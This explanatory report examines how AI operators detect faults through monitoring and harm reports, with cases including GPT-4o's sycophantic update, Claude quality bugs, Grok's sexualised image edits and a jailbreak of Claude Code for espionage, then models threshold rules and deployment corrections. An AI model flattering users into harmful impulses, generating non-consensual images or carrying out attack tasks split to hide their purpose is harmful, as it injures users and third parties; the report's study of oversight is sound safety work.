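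| Grok undressing people in photographs | December 2025 | Complaints and outside researchers' counts | 9 January 2026 | At least 11 days |
| Hackers using Claude Code for espionage | Not disclosed | Anthropic's monitoring | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown |

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

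The update had done well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, and in an A/B test, where the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this because OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results and later called this decision "the wrong call".

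OpenAI staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had seen that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, three days after the release was complete. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but in its two accounts it did not say how many complaints it received or separate their influence from that of internal measurements.

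User feedback had also helped cause the fault. During training, a scoring system rates a model's replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

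A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a reply, so it can miss the injuries and losses that harm reports describe. Users may like potentially harmful conversations more than ordinary ones, as Sharma and colleagues found with Claude. If an operator must review any update that pushes approval below 80%, a sycophantic update that raises approval from 85% to 88% will not trigger a review, however many people it harms. The operator could also review unusually large rises, but would then have to investigate many successful updates.

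OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It did not say how many testers must object, so the commitment relies on expert discretion rather than a trigger threshold.

### Complaints about Claude

On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Users complained early that month, but the company could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

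By then Anthropic had introduced two more bugs, on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how it distributed traffic made the first bug much worse, and two days later that bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Complaints had jumped on the day of the change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. They deployed a fix on 4 September and took another two weeks to extend it to every platform.

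A hypothetical example shows why the first weeks were so confusing. Suppose 1% of normal replies and 5% of misrouted replies lead to a complaint. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.03%, too small a change to notice. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to 1.64%. An operator that recorded which server produced each reply could compare complaint rates for the two groups and would find a fivefold difference even in the first week.

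The share of requests affected also understated the share of people affected. About 30% of Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Engineers had limited access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, so they struggled to find examples of the fault. The rules protected users from unnecessary intrusion but made the investigation more dependent on users who chose to share their conversations.

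One of the later bugs, which occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, would have suited an automatic threshold. These characters are normally so rare in English conversations that even a few would be an anomaly. The bug affected some models for about a week before Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. Anthropic has since added a test for such characters.

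In March 2026, users began complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes that affected different users at different times:

- **4 March:** Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks, but it judged the trade-off worthwhile. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.
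- **26 March:** A change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, instead cleared it at every later step. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **16 April:** A new instruction told Claude to keep its answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but a wider set of tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

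The second fault passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It affected only sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic said that users who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples online allowed it to find and fix the problems.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how Stella Laurenzo, a user outside Anthropic, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Her audit was both a complaint and an anomaly measure, although few users could produce one. InfoQ also cites Fortune's report that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's initial response.

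A threshold on complaints could have helped in August 2025, because Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation. It would have helped less in 2026, when the company began investigating in early March but still needed weeks to find the causes. A rule requiring the company to undo recent changes during an investigation might have ended the first problem sooner, since an operator can reverse a change before understanding the fault.

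### Sexualised images from Grok

Unlike the Anthropic cases, which concerned the quality of answers, a case at X, Elon Musk's social media platform, involved direct harm to people who had never used the AI system. During December 2025, users increasingly asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to alter photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed or in bikinis. Simple requests were enough, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

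Because the Grok account posted its images publicly, outsiders could count them. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to an age-estimating AI model (AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026)).

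Estimates of the volume varied widely. On 31 December, the company Copyleaks put it at roughly one non-consensual image a minute (Gülen, *EU and UK eye investigations into X over Grok's lack of safeguards*, 2026). The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of posts from 5 to 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January (Holyrood, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*), an average of about 11,400 an hour.

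Oh's figure is more than 100 times Copyleaks' estimate. Use of the feature may have grown in the days between the two estimates, but the researchers also used different methods, and "sexually suggestive" is a broader category than non-consensual nudity. A threshold of 1,000 images an hour would have been far above one estimate and far below the other two, so such a rule needs an agreed definition and a counting method.

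Formal complaints were a much weaker signal. Australia's online safety regulator described an increase "from almost none to several reports", according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. A threshold of 100 complaints would have missed this increase, but a rule triggered by any sharp rise from near zero might have caught it.

Governments and the company responded over about a month. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records most of the official steps.

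| Date | Company | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | The Grok account posts an apology for sexualised images of two girls | |
| 2–3 January | Musk warns users who make illegal content | France opens an investigation; India demands a report on corrective action |
| 4–5 January | X says it removes illegal material and suspends accounts | The UK media regulator, Ofcom, demands an explanation |
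| 8–9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok |
| 10–12 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

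The company knew about the problem well before it restricted the feature. The Star's *How AI 'deepfakes' became Elon Musk's latest scandal* (2026) reports that the company's first statements threatened action against users who made or posted illegal content. If Oh's rate had stayed constant, each day of delay would have added about 160,000 images. A threshold that triggered only an investigation would have done little here, because the missing step was a decision to restrict the system.

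The limit on 9 January was only a partial correction because paying users could still make the same images. Verified users had accounted for 22% of image generation, so excluding everyone else could have cut the total by 78% if paying users had carried on as before. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, which suggests that X had also added safeguards.

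Measurements on X did not cover the separate Grok website, where users could create much more explicit material. AI Forensics reported that people could still produce sexualised images with Grok on 20 January. The count on one product can therefore fall while harm continues on another, particularly where the images are private and outsiders can't count them.

The regulators have moved more slowly than the company. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's January restrictions but kept its investigation open, and in October it was still deciding whether X had broken the law. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had meanwhile found Grok generating sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

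### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Individual scandals may give a distorted picture of how operators usually detect faults. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, has a broader record. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents from the company's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and compares them with an equal number from its other cloud services.

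| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents detected by automated monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' detections | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's detections | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to resolve (in undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Monitors on the AI services therefore missed more failures and raised more false alarms, so changing their thresholds would not have been enough. Chen and colleagues noted that many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview.

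However, monitors sent 90.7% of the incidents they detected to the right team on the first attempt, compared with 85.7% for people, and engineers resolved those incidents faster. Automatic alerts often named the failing service and linked to instructions for fixing it, while a customer's complaint might only describe a strange answer.

The study covers reliability more than social harm. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or failing services and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. One monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within 60 minutes. It would not have detected GPT-4o's sycophancy, because a flattering reply counts as a successful call.

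The 38.3% figure also combines reports from customers with those from Microsoft's own engineers, so it doesn't measure how often harm reports reveal faults. Business customers know when a service has stopped working and have a place to report it, unlike many people harmed by an AI system's decisions. People's share of detections could be higher for social harms, because few monitors check for them, or these harms could go undetected altogether.

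### When monitoring came first

Automated monitoring has an advantage when misuse leaves an unusual pattern in an operator's logs. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small technical tasks. Each request looked legitimate on its own, and the pattern emerged "only in aggregate", Anthropic's Jacob Klein told VentureBeat in *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations a second. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity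 was sustained.

The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. This narrow deployment correction left Claude Code available to everyone else. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and already got into a handful. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long its monitoring took to detect it.

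Its account also does not specify which measurement triggered the alarm, or at what level. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* page lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as ways the company finds misuse. The case is good evidence that an operator's own data can reveal an attack before a public complaint does, but weaker evidence for a fixed numerical threshold. Monitoring can also miss coordinated activity, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

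Detecting a problem early is of limited use if the threshold for the next step is too high. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Human reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it, but the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for telling the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

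The attack on 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, left eight victims dead, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with experts several months before the letter of 26 February. It made them more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account to the police. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, only after the police had named the attacker.

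If the new criteria had applied in June 2025, OpenAI would have told the police, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the shooting. More flexible criteria will also lead OpenAI to report more users who pose no danger. OpenAI's letter doesn't include figures for how many dangerous users go unreported or how many harmless ones are reported, so we can't evaluate the new threshold from this case alone.

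### Failures missing from the record

All these cases became public, so they are a poor sample of AI failures. Suppose an operator releases 100 faulty updates. Its monitors catch 90 during small trials, users discover six of the others, and nobody notices the last four. If the operator publishes accounts only of faults that reached the public, users will appear to have found every fault. Microsoft's internal records are less biased because they include incidents that never made the news. In those records, monitors detected more incidents than people did.

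The four unnoticed faults would appear in neither kind of record. They might be trivial or include a slow harm that users had no reason to connect with AI. Counting more public incidents would not show which is true.

Public cases also reveal little about false alarms. Complaints rise and fall even when nothing has changed, which caused Anthropic's difficulty in August 2025. Companies rarely publish postmortems of months when users complained but the system was working normally. Without data from those months, nobody can calculate how often a given number of complaints would have triggered a needless review.

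An operator could learn more by deliberately introducing faults and recording which signals revealed them and how soon. It could do this safely with simulated users, or with harmless faults, such as misplaced characters, in a small share of real answers. It would be unethical to give people in crisis dangerous advice to see whether they complained, so this method would provide the least evidence about reports of the most serious harms.

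## Combining measurements and reports in one rule

Users noticed some faults before the operator's measurements showed them, but Anthropic detected the espionage campaign from its own data. So a rule based only on measurements or only on reports will miss some failures. A rule that uses both must specify what happens when they disagree, for example when complaints jump but the anomaly measure stays normal.

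Drug-safety researchers have the same problem when they combine voluntary reports of side effects with patients' health records. *Integrating electronic health records with other data sources* (Kim, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies that used health records alongside another source, usually voluntary reports. No source consistently gave the best evidence. In one study, adding health records improved detection when the set of records was large but not when it was small.

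### Either signal or both

Suppose a chatbot's operator checks two signals every week: an anomaly measure and a count of harm reports. When nothing is wrong, each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold. When the chatbot has a serious fault, each has a 60% chance. Suppose also that the signals are independent both with and without a fault, so one crossing its threshold doesn't change the chance that the other will.

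Suppose two independent signals each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 60% chance of catching a fault. An "either" rule requires action if at least one signal crosses its threshold, so its chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%, and its chance of catching a fault is 1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup>, or 84%. A "both" rule requires action only if both signals cross, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25%, and the chance of catching a fault to 0.6<sup>2</sup>, or 36%.

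| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | Average gap between false alarms | Chance of catching a fault in a given week | Average wait to catch a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal used alone | 5% | 20 weeks | 60% | 1.7 weeks |
| Either signal | 9.75% | 10 weeks | 84% | 1.2 weeks |
| Both signals | 0.25% | 400 weeks | 36% | 2.8 weeks |

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) applies the same formulas to pairs of medical tests. There are 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no results into a single answer. If each test is better than guessing, the only ones worth considering are "either", "both" and relying on one test alone.

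They also point out that checking the tests in sequence saves work without changing the error rates. Under a "both" rule, the operator's staff would need to read the harm reports only after the anomaly measure crossed its threshold, which happens in about 6% of weeks if 2% of weeks have a fault. But nobody would then read reports about harms that the operator doesn't measure. Most of the sequential studies in Kim and colleagues' review avoided this problem by starting with the reports and using health records to confirm them.

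### Adding up the evidence

An operator can instead use both signals to estimate the probability of a fault, and act when that probability is high enough. The estimate starts from a prior, the probability of a fault before anyone looks at that week's signals. If the prior is 2%, or about one week a year, then out of 10,000 weeks, 200 would have a fault and 9,800 would not.

| Signals that cross | Weeks with a fault | Weeks without a fault | Probability of a fault |
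|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 | 8,844.5 | 0.4% |
| Exactly one | 96 | 931 | 9% |
| Both | 72 | 24.5 | 75% |

When only one signal crosses its threshold, it is usually a false alarm, because normal weeks are much more common than faulty ones. When both cross, a fault is more likely than a false alarm.

This is Bayes' rule, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) writes in terms of odds. A 2% prior probability of a fault means odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. A signal is 12 times as likely to cross its threshold with a fault as without one (60% against 5%), so each crossing multiplies the odds by 12. Each signal that doesn't cross multiplies them by 0.42 (40% against 95%). If one signal crosses and the other doesn't, the odds become 0.103, a 9% probability of a fault. If both cross, the odds become 2.94, a 75% probability.

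A measure that stays below its threshold therefore counts as evidence, and the operator should not confuse this with missing data. If complaints cross their threshold while a logging failure has disabled the anomaly measure, the operator should leave the 0.42 out of the calculation, which makes the probability of a fault 20%.

Adding up evidence works better if the operator uses the size of each change as well as whether it crosses a threshold. Suppose both signals follow bell curves, so that each threshold is about 1.65 standard deviations above normal. In a week when both signals are 1.5 standard deviations above normal, neither crosses its threshold, so an "either" rule does nothing. But the probability of a fault is about 14%, higher than it typically is when only one signal crosses. A threshold on the sum of the two deviations could catch 85% of faults with a 5% chance of a false alarm.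 The "either" rule catches slightly fewer faults and produces about twice as many false alarms. However, a sum is harder to explain to the public than a count of crossings, and it depends more on the bell-curve assumption.

### When a fault is likely enough to act

The probability of a fault at which an operator should act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let C be the harm from acting when nothing is wrong, including the loss to people who rely on the service. Let L be the net harm averted by acting when there is a fault. Suppose a fault would do 60 units of harm before anyone fixed it, and a restriction would prevent 20 of those units but cause 1 unit of harm through lost service. Then L is 19 and C is 1.

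If p is the probability of a fault, acting brings an expected benefit of pL and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(C + L)

With C at 1 and L at 19, the action level is 1/20, or 5%. One signal gives a probability of 9%, so it justifies the restriction. The formula comes from medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that Pauker and Kassirer described the idea in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when no further tests are available.

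Withdrawing the chatbot altogether might prevent all 60 units of harm but cause 30 through lost service, so C and L would both be 30. The formula then gives an action level of 50%, but this compares withdrawal only with doing nothing, and the operator could choose the restriction instead. Compared with the restriction, withdrawal raises C by 29 and L by 11, so it is the better choice only above 29/(29 + 11), or 72.5%. Even two signals, at 75%, only slightly exceed that level.

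If the suspected fault could kill people, and L were 30 times as large for both responses, the level for withdrawal would fall from 72.5% to 8%, and one signal would be enough. Such faults are presumably rarer, which lowers the prior, but one death report with a chat log attached may be much stronger evidence than an ordinary crossing.

### When the signals are linked

The 75% figure assumes that the two signals are independent, and news coverage can easily make them rise together. After a television report about chatbots and suicide, more users might complain, and others might test the chatbot with unusually difficult questions, which would raise its rate of bad replies. Both signals could then cross their thresholds even though nobody had changed the chatbot.

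New Zealand had a surge of this kind after it moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that reports of adverse reactions averaged 6 a month before any media coverage and 79 a month while television news was covering the switch. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from an average of 0.4 a month to 24. The researchers attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms and blame them on the drug. The patients' distress could still be real, so a reviewer who finds no fault in a product shouldn't assume that people invented their complaints.

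Patients in France reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, most of them attributed to a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox, amid widespread media coverage. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation but could not find one.

Even a weak correlation between the signals greatly reduces the value of a double crossing. In the table below, a correlation of 0 means the signals are independent, and 1 would mean they always cross together. The other assumptions are unchanged.

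| Correlation | Both cross in a normal week | Both cross in a week with a fault | Probability of a fault when both cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 36% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 42% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 54% | 22% |

At a correlation of 0.25, a double crossing no longer justifies withdrawal. The probability after a lone crossing stays at 9% as the correlation rises, because lone crossings become rarer by the same proportion in both kinds of week. The case for restriction therefore depends less on the correlation than the case for withdrawal does.

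Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, show how wrong it can be to assume that two tests are independent. They studied patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test caught 90% of cancers and correctly cleared 90% of other patients. If the two tests had been independent, a rule that flagged patients when either test was positive would have caught 99% of cancers and cleared 81% of the others. In the records, the second test caught no cancer that the first had missed, and the rule cleared 86% of the others. The data included only ten cancers, so the result is imprecise.

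When the correlation is unknown, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. An operator's own history may not be enough to estimate it. In two years of normal weeks, an operator would expect 0.3 double crossings if the signals were independent and 1.5 if their correlation were 0.25. Even in the second case, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing none. Comparing the full weekly figures would reveal more than counting double crossings, but two quiet years might not include the kind of news story that links the signals.

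Publicity can also push the signals in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues note that after a public warning about a drug, people report more side effects but doctors may prescribe it to fewer patients at risk, so the harm becomes harder to find in health records. If a scandal drives vulnerable users away from a chatbot, complaints could rise while the number of bad replies falls. A rule that requires both signals would then miss a real fault. Measuring the rate of bad replies instead of the number helps, but not if the people who leave are the ones the chatbot was failing.

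### When the inputs are guesses

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows the prior or the losses from a wrong decision, so it only makes guesses look precise. Doctors have the same difficulty when deciding whether to treat a patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold depends on subjective weights for risks and benefits, and that there is no consensus on the best way to set it.

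Nixon and colleagues offer a partial answer. A doctor can calculate how much worse undertreatment would have to be than overtreatment to justify treating, without putting a number on every consequence. That ratio is (1 − p)/p. In one of their examples, p is the patient's 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so failing to treat would have to be about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They doubt that it is, and recommend waiting.

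For the chatbot, the same calculation gives the minimum ratio of L to C.

| Prior | Probability of a fault after one signal | L must exceed | Probability of a fault after both signals | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 39 × C | 42% | 1.4 × C |
| 2% | 9% | 9.7 × C | 75% | 0.34 × C |
| 10% | 36% | 1.8 × C | 94% | 0.06 × C |

After one signal, the decision depends heavily on the prior. With L at 19 times C, a single crossing justifies the restriction only if the prior is above about 1%. The operator could estimate the prior from its own record of faults, and use a higher one in the weeks after a major update. After two independent signals, the restriction is justified in every row, so people who disagree about the prior can still agree on what to do.

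Operators can also work with ranges, as Mengesha and colleagues do for harm and exposure when they give each estimate an uncertainty factor and draw thousands of random values from the resulting range. If the 2% prior and the ratio of 19 could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the restriction would be worthwhile in about 80% of draws after one signal and in nearly all of them after two independent signals.

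None of this settles how to weigh a death against a week without a chatbot. An operator that chooses the ratio has a reason to set it low, because its users bear most of L. A regulator could instead set the ratio after hearing from both operators and users, and publish it before any signal crosses its threshold. The ratio would still be a judgment, but critics could see and challenge it. An operator that decides to wait without using a formula also makes this judgment, but doesn't state it.

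### A model rule for a consumer chatbot

The rule below illustrates how a regulator might write these ideas down. Its figures are hypothetical and would need testing on real data.

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Consumer chatbots with at least 1 million weekly users |
| Measure | The weekly share of replies to users in crisis that fall short of a published clinical standard. Software rates the replies, and clinicians check a random sample of 200. |
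| Harm reports | The number of different people who report, in a given week, harm from the past 28 days. Complaints about price or service do not count. |
| Baseline window | The 26 weeks before the rule takes effect. The operator may reset the baseline only after comparing the old and new versions side by side. |
| Crossing | A figure at least 20% above its baseline and at least 1.65 standard deviations above it |
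| Minimum count | 50 substandard replies for the measure, or 10 people for harm reports |
| If one signal crosses | The operator stops extending recent updates to more users, and a reviewer examines the evidence. |
| If both cross within a week of each other | The operator withdraws the current version within 24 hours, unless the reviewer finds in writing that an outside event explains both crossings. |
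| Severity override | One report of a death or life-threatening injury, supported by a chat log, has the same effect as both signals. |
| Required reviewer | A clinician who does not work on the product. If both signals cross or the override applies, the clinician must come from outside the company. |
| Deadline | The operator notifies the regulator within three days of any crossing and sends the reviewer's findings within 30 days. |
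| Revision date | 1 December 2027, using the first year's record of false alarms and misses |

If the signals are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the rule would cause about five needless reviews a year. An operator that applied it separately to 20 kinds of harm would have about 100 a year.

The rule lets the signals cross a week apart because people may take several days to complain. This raises the rate of false double crossings from about one every 400 weeks to about one every 140. With a correlation of 0.25, there would be about one a year. The exception for outside events is meant to prevent needless withdrawals, but an operator could use it to explain away a real fault, so the rule requires an outside reviewer.

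The minimum counts stop a handful of complaints from crossing a threshold, but they make the rule less sensitive for smaller services and for harms that few people report. The override covers only the most serious of these cases. It also depends on someone having the chat log, which a bereaved family may not be able to get without the operator's help.

### How published guidance compares

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also combines measurements and reports. It tells organisations to monitor unusual outputs, shifts in classifiers' confidence scores and spikes in user reports. It says they should be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before they know the cause, and should define what triggers escalation at each stage of the response.

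Microsoft's guidance sets no numerical thresholds, and it doesn't cover what to do if reports spike while outputs look normal. It is written for organisations with very different products, so a single set of numbers would suit few of them. But two companies could follow the guidance and respond to the same evidence in opposite ways, and a regulator could not say that either had broken it.

Microsoft argues in a post on its security blog that escalating unnecessarily has minor consequences, while escalating late can have serious ones. In the formula, a small C and a large L give a low action level, so one signal should be enough to alert a specialist. This argument does not extend to withdrawing a product, where C is large. The post also warns that a severity framework can guide judgment but not replace it. Under the model rule, reviewers use judgment in reaching a decision, but whether a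 review takes place is not left to judgment.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend adding reports from users, trusted researchers and business partners to automated monitoring. They would let operators filter out repetitive alerts, but never alerts about severe harms or new types of anomaly. If a rule required both a measured anomaly and a report, with no override, operators would not act on a severe harm that only one of them showed. This would defeat the purpose of exempting severe harms from filtering.

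Sidhu and colleagues also examined the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA) explicitly described both a channel for outside reports and monitoring of their systems' outputs. The other companies may do more than they publish, but outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether they collect both signals or how they combine them.

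## Deciding what happens when a threshold is crossed

An operator has many options between doing nothing and switching a system off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists them for developers of the most capable AI models, because some dangers appear only after release. The right choice depends on each correction's drawbacks, how fast it works and who has the authority to impose it.

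### The range of corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five categories: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the system, restricting its features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. They mention returning to an earlier version only in passing, but OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o shows how useful that can be after a bad update.

| Correction | Example | Main cost | Speed |
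|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban accounts involved in an attack, or admit only approved customers | Innocent people lose access if the operator misidentifies them | Immediate for known accounts, but finding them can take days |
| Limit use | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Heavy users get less done | Immediate, but it slows harm without stopping it |
| Restrict features | Filter dangerous outputs, or stop an agent from browsing the web | Filters also block some harmless requests | Immediate for switching off a feature, but days or weeks for training a new filter |
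| Ban certain uses | Forbid use in driverless cars | Customers in that field need a substitute | Slow, because the operator must find out what its customers do |
| Roll back | Restore last month's version | Users lose improvements, including security fixes | About a day for GPT-4o |
| Withdraw | Remove the model from the market | Everyone loses the service | Less than seven hours for Anthropic's Fable 5 |

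A narrow correction disrupts fewer users than a cap on all use, but an operator can make one only after finding where the harm comes from. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations run past 100 messages, and these produce 60% of its harmful replies. Resetting every conversation at 100 messages could prevent up to 60% of the harm while interrupting only 5% of conversations. A cap that halved all use would prevent about 50% of the harm and inconvenience nearly everyone.

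Rollback also requires less knowledge, but it fails if the old version has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues note that an operator may need to withdraw earlier versions too when it can't tell whether rolling back would help.

The operator cannot apply any of these corrections to copies of the model it does not control. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason, and Khawam (2026) warns in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. The developer can delete the download page, and companies that host the model can restrict their own services, but anyone who already has the weights can keep running them and remove the safeguards. When an open model crosses a threshold, the developer can therefore issue a warning or an improved version but cannot recall the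 model, so any decision to withhold it has to come before release.

An open model can also force an operator to withdraw a closed one. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, users of a leaked model develop attacks that defeat the filters on another company's model faster than that company can repair them. The company withdraws its model from the market, although the model had not changed and had been safe for six months.

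### Automatic halts in stock markets

O'Brien and colleagues would let some corrections start automatically, particularly when a failure spreads quickly or a company has promised to respect a threshold. They would leave other corrections to people, who can deliberate and can act when the monitoring misses something.

US stock exchanges have had an automatic rule for halting trading since 1988 and adopted its present thresholds in 2012. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops across the market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The two shorter halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

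The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (MWCB Working Group, 2021) gives the time of each halt.

| Date | Halt began | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

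The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and their self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms, so the industry was judging its own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used trading records and also found that the halts seemed to stabilise the market overall. Investors bought more of the worst-hit shares, although prices swung more widely just after trading resumed.

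The halt on 16 March came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auction. A human reviewer might have waited for fuller data. The exchanges considered changing the rule to prevent such early halts but decided not to.

China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index, up or down, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33 p.m., according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, so the loss grew from 5% to 7% in about six minutes of trading. On 7 January, the market closed after 13 minutes of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening, as Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reported. China's securities regulator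 said the rule had amplified the market's swings, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

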